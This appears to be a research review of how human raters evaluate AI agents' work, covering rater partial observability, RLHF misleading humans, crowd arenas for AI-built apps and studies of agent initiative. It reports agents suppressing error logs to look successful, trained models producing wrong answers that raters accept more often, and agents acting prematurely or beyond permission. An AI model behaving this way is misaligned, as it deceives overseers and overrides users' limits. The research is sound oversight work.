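Raters usually see less of the work than the agent did, and they may have minutes to judge something that would take hours to verify. For example, a reviewer can tell that an agent never ran its tests only if the log records test runs and the reviewer reads that far. A vote for one patch over another may therefore reflect what the rater could see of the work. In experiments under these conditions, people accepted a lot of wrong work, and training the models raised people's approval without making the work more correct. The most detailed results come from text answers and short programs. Researchers have also watched people check agents that use a web browser, but with only 12 participants per study.

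### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who compares two runs of an agent from incomplete records such as logs. The rater forms a belief about what happened in each run and tends to choose the run that seems better under that belief. The choices follow the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model trained on enough of them learns how good each run looks:

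G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is what happened and o is the part the rater saw. G(s′) is the true value of a possible course of events s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater gives it after seeing o. Training pushes the agent toward a high average G_obs, but the user wants a high average G.

The rater overestimates a run when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two distortions, both of which compare the trained agent with a truly optimal one. In "deceptive inflation", the trained agent looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it more. In "overjustification", the rater underestimates the trained agent less, but its work is worse. They liken overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the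 next steps.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software. Suppose, with made-up values, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a failure with the error message suppressed is worth −6, because the user discovers it later. Not trying is worth 0. On average, an attempt that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and an attempt that suppresses them is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. The agent should therefore try the installation and leave any errors visible.

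But a suppressed failure leaves the same empty log as no attempt. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the rater values the log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4, more than the 1 for an open attempt. Training then favors suppression, and the rater overestimates the agent by 2.4 points on average. The incentive disappears once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message.

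Too much suspicion from raters causes overjustification. Suppose another installer always works and prints nothing when it does. A quiet success is worth 6 points to the user, and a success with a long log is worth 5 because the user has to read it. If the rater thinks there is only a 50% chance that a silent log means success, and otherwise assumes the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, the quiet installation looks worth 3. Training then favors the long log, and the user loses a point. Agents could also learn to add tests and summaries mainly to reassure raters, which would explain some of the extra material in a patch like B.

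Lang and colleagues prove that an agent fully optimized on the rater's choices must show at least one of these two distortions if the same events always produce the same log and the behavior that looks best to the rater differs from the behavior that is best. The theorem doesn't establish how large the distortion will be, or that the agent will do more work. In one of their simulations, the rater was 90% confident that a silent log meant a successful installation, and the trained agent skipped the installation.

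### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after its training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They also saw the model's answer and argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

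For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained models with two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar answers, made without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

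| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

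Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters tried at least as hard on programs from the trained model as on those from the original. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original, and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to read. Raters had to rely more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the raters' tests found errors in the original model's program but not in the trained model's, even though the original's passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. On the reading task, the trained model gave more convincing false evidence and contradicted itself less.

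When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. But the models had only seven billion parameters, and the programming reward was the researchers' imitation of human checking. The experiment also doesn't show that raters wanted more work, because the trained model gained approval for programs with errors that were harder to find, not for programs with more features.

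Reviewers can miss bugs even when they spend a long time looking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to review short pieces of code containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Language models prompted or trained to criticize code still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and to a lesser extent to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to make them hard for an AI critic to find, so the comparison was not designed to favor the models.

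### Checking agents, research reports and apps

Raters of an agent's work have to check the steps it took as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, participants had the agent compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed runs gave a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

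Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The discrepancy was visible on the screen, so partial observability can also occur when people don't manage to look at everything they are shown.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using different summaries. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% when given a list of requirements and assumptions. These differences are uncertain because the tasks also differed between summaries.

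Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features into a new interface and tested it against the original on a set of answers, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, and average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. But judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.82 on a 7-point scale) than with the original (3.64).

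Even specialists find research reports hard to check. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written reports on topics in which they had published. The experts correctly labeled 60.8% of the 143 claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Because 120 of these claims were false, a person who rejected all of them would have scored 84%. The experts mislabeled 56 claims, and only 23 of the 143 were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. Huang and colleagues had planted most of the errors, modeling them on real ones, so experts might miss a different share of the errors in ordinary reports.

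Raters also usually don't have time to check a whole report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation errors in such reports, people took about ten minutes for each annotation task. If every claim took that long, a report with 200 claims would take more than 33 hours to check. Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours.

A rater who only looks at the finished product may miss problems that are obvious in use. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, asked annotators with web development experience to compare 160 pairs of web apps from full-page screenshots. They had the list of requirements, but disagreements centered on interactive behavior that only someone operating the app could check, such as whether a filter worked or whether the app blocked an action that exceeded a limit.

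One task in *WebCoder* required five changes to an existing school website. The finished pages from different models looked nearly identical, but when an AI judge operated them, it found that they met anywhere from one to all five of the requirements. In another task's app, a store dashboard, users could put up to six stores on a watch list, and trying to add a seventh was supposed to trigger a message. When the judge filled the list and clicked on another store, the app blocked the addition but showed no message. A screenshot of the full list would look the same with or without this fault.

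In an experiment with the 3D program Blender, an agent made little progress when people commented only on how its scenes looked. It wrote and reused code in response, but its full-scene success rate was 0%, where success meant that every object was present, touched the ground, avoided collisions and had a plausible size. Different bugs could cause the same visible flaw, so the agent couldn't work out from the comments what to fix, and it moved from one failure to another. Its scenes began to improve steadily only after the researchers supplied a little knowledge about the code. The people in this experiment were correcting an agent, not choosing between outputs, but a rater comparing two pictures can't see the code either.

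### Does a larger patch make errors harder to find?

Wang, Yang and colleagues report that agents' successful patches are consistently longer than the reference patches for the same tasks, and argue that this makes agents' work harder to verify. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, finds that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is consistent with longer code being harder to review, but AI-generated code may also differ in quality, style or the kind of task it is written for. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would hide the same bug in a short patch and a long one and compare how often reviewers found it.

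*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents and by people in the same projects. Agents' pull requests often got no visible review, and when they were reviewed, it was usually by other agents or by agents and people together. Overall human participation was similar for both kinds, but on agents' pull requests, more of it consisted of giving the agent instructions. A comment on a pull request is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the code.

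People may also get good results from work they don't fully understand. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students work on programming tasks with a coding agent and with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that leaves more of the work to the user. With the agent, the students completed 35% more tasks correctly and spent about half as much of their own time, but they reported difficulty understanding its output. A user who accepts such work may be right to do so, but their acceptance is weak evidence that each part is correct.

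### How visible completeness stands in for correctness

When correctness is hard to check, people judge by something easier to assess. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Others pointed to the evidence shown, and one wrote that it covered all the criteria they could think of. Participants also tended to check the parts where errors would be easy to see, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

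With patch B, a rater can confirm at a glance that the tests, README page and validation exist, but not that they work. To find out whether the validation is safe, the rater would have to check all the code that calls the function for anything that expects `None`. The rater also can't tell whether the tests are any good until someone runs them on the original bug.

This can happen even when raters are careful. If four out of five tests written by agents are useful, it is reasonable for a rater to give a test some credit without checking it. But if training rewards the agent for tests regardless of quality, the useful share can fall without raters noticing. Lang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their model. A rater who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave could correct for what the log leaves out, but they consider it unrealistic to expect raters to know this.

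The same reasoning can favor patch A. A rater who can read all of a one-line fix may trust it more than a large patch, and a rater who has been misled by agents' tests may give them no credit. The verification studies don't show which reaction is more common, because participants were asked whether work was correct rather than which of two patches they preferred. The studies do show that a preference for patch B would be poor evidence that its additions work.

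### What improves checking

Written critiques have produced some of the largest gains. Huang and colleagues showed experts the verdicts and evidence of AI fact-checkers, then let them revise their own labels. Accuracy on claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after one round of revision and to 90.9% after three, with stronger fact-checkers in each round. In the first round of revision, the experts corrected a wrong label after seeing a correct verdict on 22.4% of these claims, and changed a right label to a wrong one on 2.8%. But the experts had already studied the claims, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The initial unaided labeling took 65.5% of their total effort, and the three rounds of revision took the rest.

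McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with an AI critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic alone. In another test, the critic looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers.

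More recent models can review larger changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs from real pull requests, half of which people had caught before the code was merged and half only afterward. Counting only its five main findings, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. The human catch rate of 50% results from how the researchers assembled the benchmark, so the results don't measure how much better the agent is than a person. They do suggest that people and the agent together would find more bugs than people alone.

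Critiques can also make patches larger. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a lower rate than for suggestions from people. The adopted AI suggestions came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. A developer who uses AI critics to help raters spot errors could therefore reward more unrequested code, unless the raters also judge whether each suggestion belongs in the patch.

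Running the work helps when the rater tries the right things. The judge in *WebCoder* found the missing message by filling the watch list, a step that followed directly from the written requirement. Wen's raters could run the programs, but after training they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, because a few simple tests weren't enough. The benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem. For patch B, passing an empty string to each part of the program that uses the date parser would reveal more than running the four tests that came with the patch.

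The evidence on time is less clear, since none of these studies gave some raters longer than others to do the same job. In the Magentic-UI study of summaries, participants caught the most errors when they had the list of requirements, and spent an average of 542 seconds on wrong answers. But they caught more errors with the cited text than with the flowchart, even though they spent less time on wrong answers (294 seconds versus 427). The material participants were shown may have mattered more than the time they spent on it.

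Developers could also correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases in which ordinary training never produced the best behavior. When they gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the rater's beliefs, it found the best behavior in three of the four. Real raters' beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person, so Lang and colleagues also mention combining many ratings based on partial records with a smaller number of more expensive ones based on everything the agent did.

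## Crowd votes on AI-built code and web apps

Public arenas let visitors try two AI-built programs before choosing between them, so voters can judge behavior that a screenshot wouldn't show. Voters reject apps that don't run, and they also seem to reward visual polish. It is much less clear whether they reward unrequested features, because no study below varied an app's features while keeping everything else the same. Much of the evidence concerns models that write a complete program in one response, although the newest arena tests agents that create and edit files over many steps.

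### From votes to a ranking

The best-known arenas grew out of a research group called LMSYS and have since operated under the names LMArena and Arena. The first, Chatbot Arena, compares text answers. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes a version for web apps that opened in December 2024. A visitor typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each wrote an app, and the visitor tried both and voted. InfoQ (2025) reported that Code Arena, where models work as agents, succeeded it in November 2025. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate arena covering ten programming languages.

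WebDev Arena and BigCodeArena both turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that gave patches A and B their scores, but they score models instead of individual outputs. Each vote counts as a win for the model that built the preferred app, and the arena computes the scores that best fit all the wins and losses. In an early WebDev Arena ranking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1,363 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1,246. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so this gap implies that the newer model would win about 66% of votes between the two. As with the patches, we can't tell from the scores why voters preferred its apps.

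### Separating style from substance

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a partial remedy for Chatbot Arena. "Style control" adds measurable differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. A regression estimates all of these values together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length term absorbs that advantage, and a model gets less credit for being wordy.

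Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to compare the four effects.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. If one unit on the rescaled measure is a standard deviation, as is common, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time if the two models were equally strong. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but only 0.031 when it also controlled for length, so much of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

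The correction changed some ranks considerably. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. But the correction is based on correlations, and LMSYS warned that long answers may also be better, for example because they work through a problem step by step. In that case, the correction removes some credit for quality. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

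This problem would be worse for apps. A calendar that lets people edit events needs more code than one that only displays them, so a correction for code length would penalize a requested editing feature as much as an unrequested one. Counting headers and lists also wouldn't measure how polished an app looks.

It is unclear whether Arena now makes any such correction for code. LMArena's launch announcement for Code Arena, *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, does not mention style control. It describes "bias audits", which measure how a planned change to the voting interface would affect votes so that the team can compensate, but these do not address differences between the apps. Arena's later description of Code Arena's web development categories lists breaking down results by execution success and visual quality as future work.

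### What voters ask for and how they check it

Requests on WebDev Arena were short. The median was 11 tokens, and half of all requests had between 7 and 29. Many visitors used a sample prompt from the main screen. The five most common prompts, which included requests for clones of the code editor VS Code and the chat app WhatsApp, appeared about 16,000 times among 103,096 votes. When LMArena removed duplicates, 61,473 votes remained, but the order of the models barely changed.

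The clearest sign that function matters is that 18% of votes called both apps bad, more than twice the 7.8% that called them equally good. To explain this, LMArena examined the apps' errors and found models using libraries that didn't exist or writing code that wouldn't compile. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters still see apps with errors, so the site doesn't filter out such failures. These votes show that people expect an app to work, but not how they choose when both apps work or when each fails in a different place.

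Code Arena has collected more data, with 123,082 votes on 46 models in its leaderboard for HTML apps by February 24, 2026, according to Arena (2026). LMArena says voters there assess functionality, usability and fidelity to the request, "as well as design, taste, and aesthetics". A voter who chooses the better-looking app is therefore applying one of the arena's criteria.

BigCodeArena gives the most detail on how people vote. Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses over five months, with help from 15 volunteers with programming experience. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run. The site showed the two results only after both programs had finished running, which avoids the kind of delivery effect found on compar:IA. Code Arena, by contrast, shows apps while the agents are still building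 them.

Most people tested the programs briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a visual interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Users of apps built with React, the most common web framework on the site, clicked about six times on average. That is enough to see the layout and try a main feature, but probably not to find a fault like the missing message in the *WebCoder* dashboard.

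Longer inspection mostly led to the same choices. Zhuo and colleagues asked two experts to run the code from 470 conversations and vote again, with up to ten minutes per comparison. The experts agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the original votes, and with each other 83.2% of the time. This suggests that the quick votes were not careless, but it doesn't show that they reflected whether the code was correct, because the experts also gave a preference and may have shared the voters' taste for a polished interface.

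Voters could also say which program was better on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. They had no option for whether a program did more than the user wanted, so a voter who disliked an unrequested feature would have had to record the objection under another category, such as maintainability.

Zhuo and colleagues built the arena on the premise that people need to run code to judge it reliably, but they did not compare votes cast with and without running it. They made a similar comparison with AI judges. Of 15 judges, 13 agreed with people's votes more often when they saw screenshots and program output as well as code. The best judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams. Another model fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains show that what programs display helps predict which one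 people prefer. But a screenshot can reveal both a broken feature and a pleasant color scheme, so the test doesn't separate the effect of working features from that of appearance.

The judges' instructions also put the most weight on implementing every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality". If voters liked additions, a judge that followed this rule would sometimes disagree with them. Testing the same judges without the words "adding or" would show whether the ban on additions contributes to the disagreement.

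### Function, finish or features

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) used the BigCodeArena votes to look for patterns in how people and an AI judge disagree. They had the judge choose a winner and explain its choice in about a fifth of the comparisons. They then gave a language model the person's votes, overall and on each aspect, and had it write the most likely reasoning behind them. Another step compared the two sets of explanations and summarized how they differed.

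According to the summary, people put interface design and visual correctness ahead of code structure and efficiency. When both programs are correct, people value completeness and adherence to the requirements more than efficiency or maintainability. In the summary, correctness and efficiency come first for scientific computing and problem solving, so the emphasis on appearance may not extend to a task like the date parser, which has no visual output.

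These are an AI model's guesses about voters, who never stated such reasons. The instructions for the summary may also have shaped it. Their example of a specific finding was that people prioritize visual correctness over code structure in web tasks when screenshots differ, and the first pattern in the summary is nearly the same. The guidance still had some predictive value, since adding its general part to the AI judge's prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 60.4% to 63.3% on comparisons that Li and colleagues had set aside for testing. Even if the summary is right, "completeness" could mean covering everything the user requested or adding more.

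One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how easily a preference for the fancier program can be misread. A user asked for a C++ program that runs Rule 30, a rule for generating patterns of cells, and prints each generation as text. Program A used plain characters. Program B added colors, which the user hadn't requested, and connected the left and right edges of the grid. The ordinary AI judge chose A because it was simpler and considered the colors unnecessary. CriterAlign's system, which compares programs criterion by criterion, chose B, partly for its colors and edge handling. Li and colleagues criticize the first verdict for focusing on surface simplicity.

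Program A, as printed in the paper, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong, a fact missing from both explanations. Starting from a single live cell, it would print a diagonal line, one character per row. Program B implements the rule correctly and prints a growing triangle that doesn't reach the edges in the 20 generations it runs. A person who ran both programs could easily have chosen B because it worked, and an analyst who saw only the choice might have attributed it to the colors.

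*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the possible reasons. Liu and colleagues drew 197 valid pairs of apps, each with a human vote, from an internal copy of Code Arena run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. Six annotators reviewed and corrected the votes, and two more checked a random fifth of them. An AI agent then explored each app, and AI judges scored its appearance, its usability and how well it met the request. The combined score, which weights all three equally, favored the same app as people did in 168 pairs (85.3%).

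Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, the human vote and the benchmark favored different apps in only one. The request involved a Sudoku game. One app had a polished interface but crashed when the player entered the game, while the other looked sparse but worked. The human vote, which was kept after the review, went to the app that crashed. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the rater giving more weight to appearance, but note that the vote alone can't establish it. The rater may also never have reached the crash.

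A single case can't show how common such choices are, and in the other 49 pairs people chose the app with the better overall score. Two-thirds of that score is based on usability and meeting the request, so the results don't support the claim that voters generally ignore function. But many of the winning apps may also have scored higher on appearance.

The data could help settle the question. Appearance and usability are only weakly correlated across apps (0.36), so in many pairs one app should look better and the other work better. Regressing the votes on the three scores would estimate how much each dimension counts, much as style control does for length. Liu and colleagues weight the scores equally instead of estimating the weights from the votes.

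Even that regression would miss unrequested features, because the benchmark's checklists cover only what was requested. To measure the effect of those features, researchers could add one to a copy of a working app and have people vote between the copy and the original. They could measure the effect of visual finish in the same way, using versions that differ only in styling.

### When the request leaves the scope open

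Elaborate apps may well win because they are what people wanted. Someone who types "Build a game of chess" leaves almost every decision to the model. Arena gives a more explicit example from Code Arena, which requests a chess game with highlighted legal moves, checkmate detection, a move history and an optional computer opponent. A visitor who typed the shorter request might well be pleased to get all of these. Checkmate is part of chess, so detecting it is a thorough way to fulfil the short request. A computer opponent is harder to classify, because the short request neither calls for one nor rules it out.

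Many requests imply far more than they state. About 29% of Code Arena's web development prompts ask for something modeled on a known product, company or interface. A WhatsApp clone could have dozens of features without going beyond WhatsApp itself, and a voter who chose the version with more of them would be rewarding completeness. Liu and colleagues collected a separate set of 369 requests from Tencent's arena for their benchmark, and annotators judged that 63.4% of them were not fully specified.

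WebDev Arena also asked for polish in its standing instructions, which described each model as an expert engineer and "a great UI/UX designer" and called for an interactive app with a consistent color palette and well-spaced components. A model that turned an 11-token request into a carefully styled app was therefore following the site's instructions. The site did limit some additions, telling models to use the charting library only if the user asked for a dashboard, graph or chart.

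People's later requests also suggest that they prefer fuller apps, though not conclusively. Zhuo and colleagues read conversations and noticed that most users tended to ask for more features in later turns. In one case, a user tested the date picker and other fields of an event planner, then called the interface "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis, graphics and colors. Such users might have preferred a fuller app from the start. But they could also get the additions they wanted by asking, so a modest first version is less of a problem than it would be if the conversation ended there.

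Other requests set limits. One Code Arena user asked for a simple tool for exploring derivatives that fit on a single screen without scrolling. An extra panel could violate that request even if it worked perfectly. Comparing votes on such requests with votes on open-ended ones would show whether people penalize additions that the request rules out.

The argument is much weaker for patch B. The programmer who asked for the date fix had an existing project and a specific fault, which left less for the agent to decide. The programmer will also have to maintain whatever the agent adds. So even if Code Arena voters strongly preferred elaborate apps, that would be poor evidence that programmers want larger bug fixes.

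### Whether developers build for the vote

The best-known case of a developer tuning a model for an arena involves chat. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score from an experimental version that it described as optimized for conversation. The version it released for download was a different one. This shows that a developer may consider a high rank worth special effort, but it isn't evidence about web apps.

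The evidence on web apps is indirect. The early WebDev Arena ranking included a model listed as "early-grok-3" and several experimental versions of Google's Gemini, so developers could learn how voters responded to a model before finishing it. BigCodeArena's votes are public, so anyone can use them to train a reward model.

Tencent has built more of the tools needed to do this. Its internal arena collects votes, and WebCraftBench, which members of its Hunyuan model team helped write, predicts those votes without further human effort. The benchmark's rankings also closely match those of the public Code Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 17 models. Liu and colleagues present it as an evaluation tool and do not report training on its scores. If a developer did train on them, the checklists would give the model no credit for unrequested features, but the judges of appearance and usability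 still might.

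## How users, annotators and code maintainers judge initiative

People whose calendar an agent edits or whose project it patches have to live with the result, unlike Arena visitors, who can leave after voting. They may also know that the help came too early or that the agent had no permission to give it. When researchers include timing, permission and burden in the question, people reject a lot of initiative, but they welcome unrequested help that is specific and places little burden on them. Most of this evidence concerns agents that act, though several studies used simulated apps or written scenarios. The evidence from working programmers is less direct, because none of it isolates their reactions to unrequested code.

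### Help that comes too early or goes too far

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as personal assistants that had to decide for themselves whether to help. Each model saw a series of events in a simulated person's email, calendar, chat and wallet, and could search files and records before taking one action or none. For example, a calendar entry for a trip might prompt the model to check which supplies are missing and whether it may buy them. It might find good reason to send a reminder but no permission to make a purchase.

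The study sorts responses into four levels:

- **Observation:** the agent looks things up at most.
- **Attention:** it alerts the user.
- **Preparation:** it drafts something without committing the user to anything.
- **Execution:** it changes the user's commitments or affects the outside world, for instance by sending a message or paying a bill.

A higher level of initiative does not mean a better one. If the agent fixing the date parser noticed the same bug in the export module, mentioning the bug would count as attention, and changing the module would count as execution.

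Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each of ten models. They saw the events so far, the evidence the agent had retrieved, its response and what happened when the action ran, which is more than most raters of agents see. They rejected 3,575 and separately judged the timing and extent of each rejected action. In 61.2% of the rejections, they found the help premature, excessive or both.

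The published rates imply that about 49% of the rejected responses were premature, 33% were excessive and 16% offered too little help. Excessive help, the category most relevant to unrequested work, accounted for about twice as many rejections as insufficient help, but most rejections did not involve an agent doing too much.

| Model | Accepted | Took no action | Wrongly took no action | Premature | Excessive |
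|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5% | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% |

The table shows six of the ten models, with percentages of all their responses. The two that annotators accepted most often had the lowest rates of premature and excessive help, and they held back in almost a third of cases. Qwen3.5-9B also held back fairly often, but annotators considered nearly half of those decisions wrong, so holding back isn't enough by itself.

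Comparisons of models at the same moments in the same scenarios also gave mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. The Pro model gained 6 points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 21 by acting when it should have held back. A larger Qwen model intervened 27 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptance rate was 14 points higher. The models differ in more than their willingness to act, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of initiative.

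Annotators objected to different faults in reminders and executions. Among rejected reminders that came at the right time, 53% gave too little help, often less than another model gave at the same moment. Among rejected executions that came at the right time, 76% went too far. In one scenario, the user's records allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive. In an ordinary comparison of the two messages, a rater who didn't know about the restriction might well have preferred the fuller one.

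### What the HALO verdicts can support

Only one annotator judged each response, and Pei and colleagues publish no measure of how often two annotators would agree. They acknowledge that a borderline response could be useful to one user and intrusive to another, so readers can't tell how many of the 3,575 rejections reflect one person's taste. The ranking of models is more reliable than the overall rejection rate, because the same annotator judged every model's responses to a given scenario and a strict one would have lowered all the models' scores.

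The scenarios' design also affects the 61.2% figure. The instructions for creating them required at least one moment when help would be premature and at least one when it would be too late. The researchers then sampled moments throughout each scenario, so a model that always acted was bound to act too early some of the time. The result shows how these models fail when restraint is sometimes correct, but it can't show how often people find agents overeager in daily life.

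The annotators also judged on behalf of an invented user. They had broadly similar backgrounds and never received repeated reminders throughout a day themselves.

### Complete work against permission

A smaller study, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), mainly examined how far an agent should go without asking. It made 30 students and professionals who regularly used language models choose between complete work and respect for the user's wishes. Participants read scenarios from the user's point of view. Most of the scenarios were adapted from Proactivity-Gym, a simulated test of agents introduced in the same paper.

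In one scenario, a person taking a language class asks an agent to add a 15-minute review session to the calendar, with notes containing three phrases and their meanings. The person also wants to confirm every entry before the agent adds it. One agent writes complete notes but adds the session without asking, while another leaves out one meaning but asks first.

When the user required approval, participants chose the incomplete work from the agent that asked for approval in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, participants chose the incomplete work only 15.0% of the time, even though the agent that produced it had followed the instruction and the agent with complete work had asked for unnecessary approval.

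People therefore valued completeness highly and usually gave it up only to avoid an agent that acted without permission. They tolerated an agent that took too little initiative better than one that took too much. But the complete notes contained only what the user had requested, so the result supports a preference for thoroughness but does not show how people judge unrequested additions, such as an extra README page.

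When the content was equally good, participants chose the agent that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons. The rate was 90.6% when the user's preference differed from the participant's own and 85.7% when it matched, so raters can evidently apply someone else's limits when they know them. But the users in these scenarios gave explicit instructions, and some repeated them, which makes the study a better test of obvious violations than of ambiguous ones.

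Participants also followed agents over a simulated week in which every task was completed correctly. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped or asked needlessly, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a 5-point scale. A return to good behavior raised it by only 1.27. In one sequence, participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness, but their trust was 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start. A preference label for that final action alone would be positive despite the lost trust.

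Agents in Proactivity-Gym often did too little. When simulated users had delegated a task completely, the agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases. HALO's agents had received no request, which may partly explain why they more often did too much than too little.

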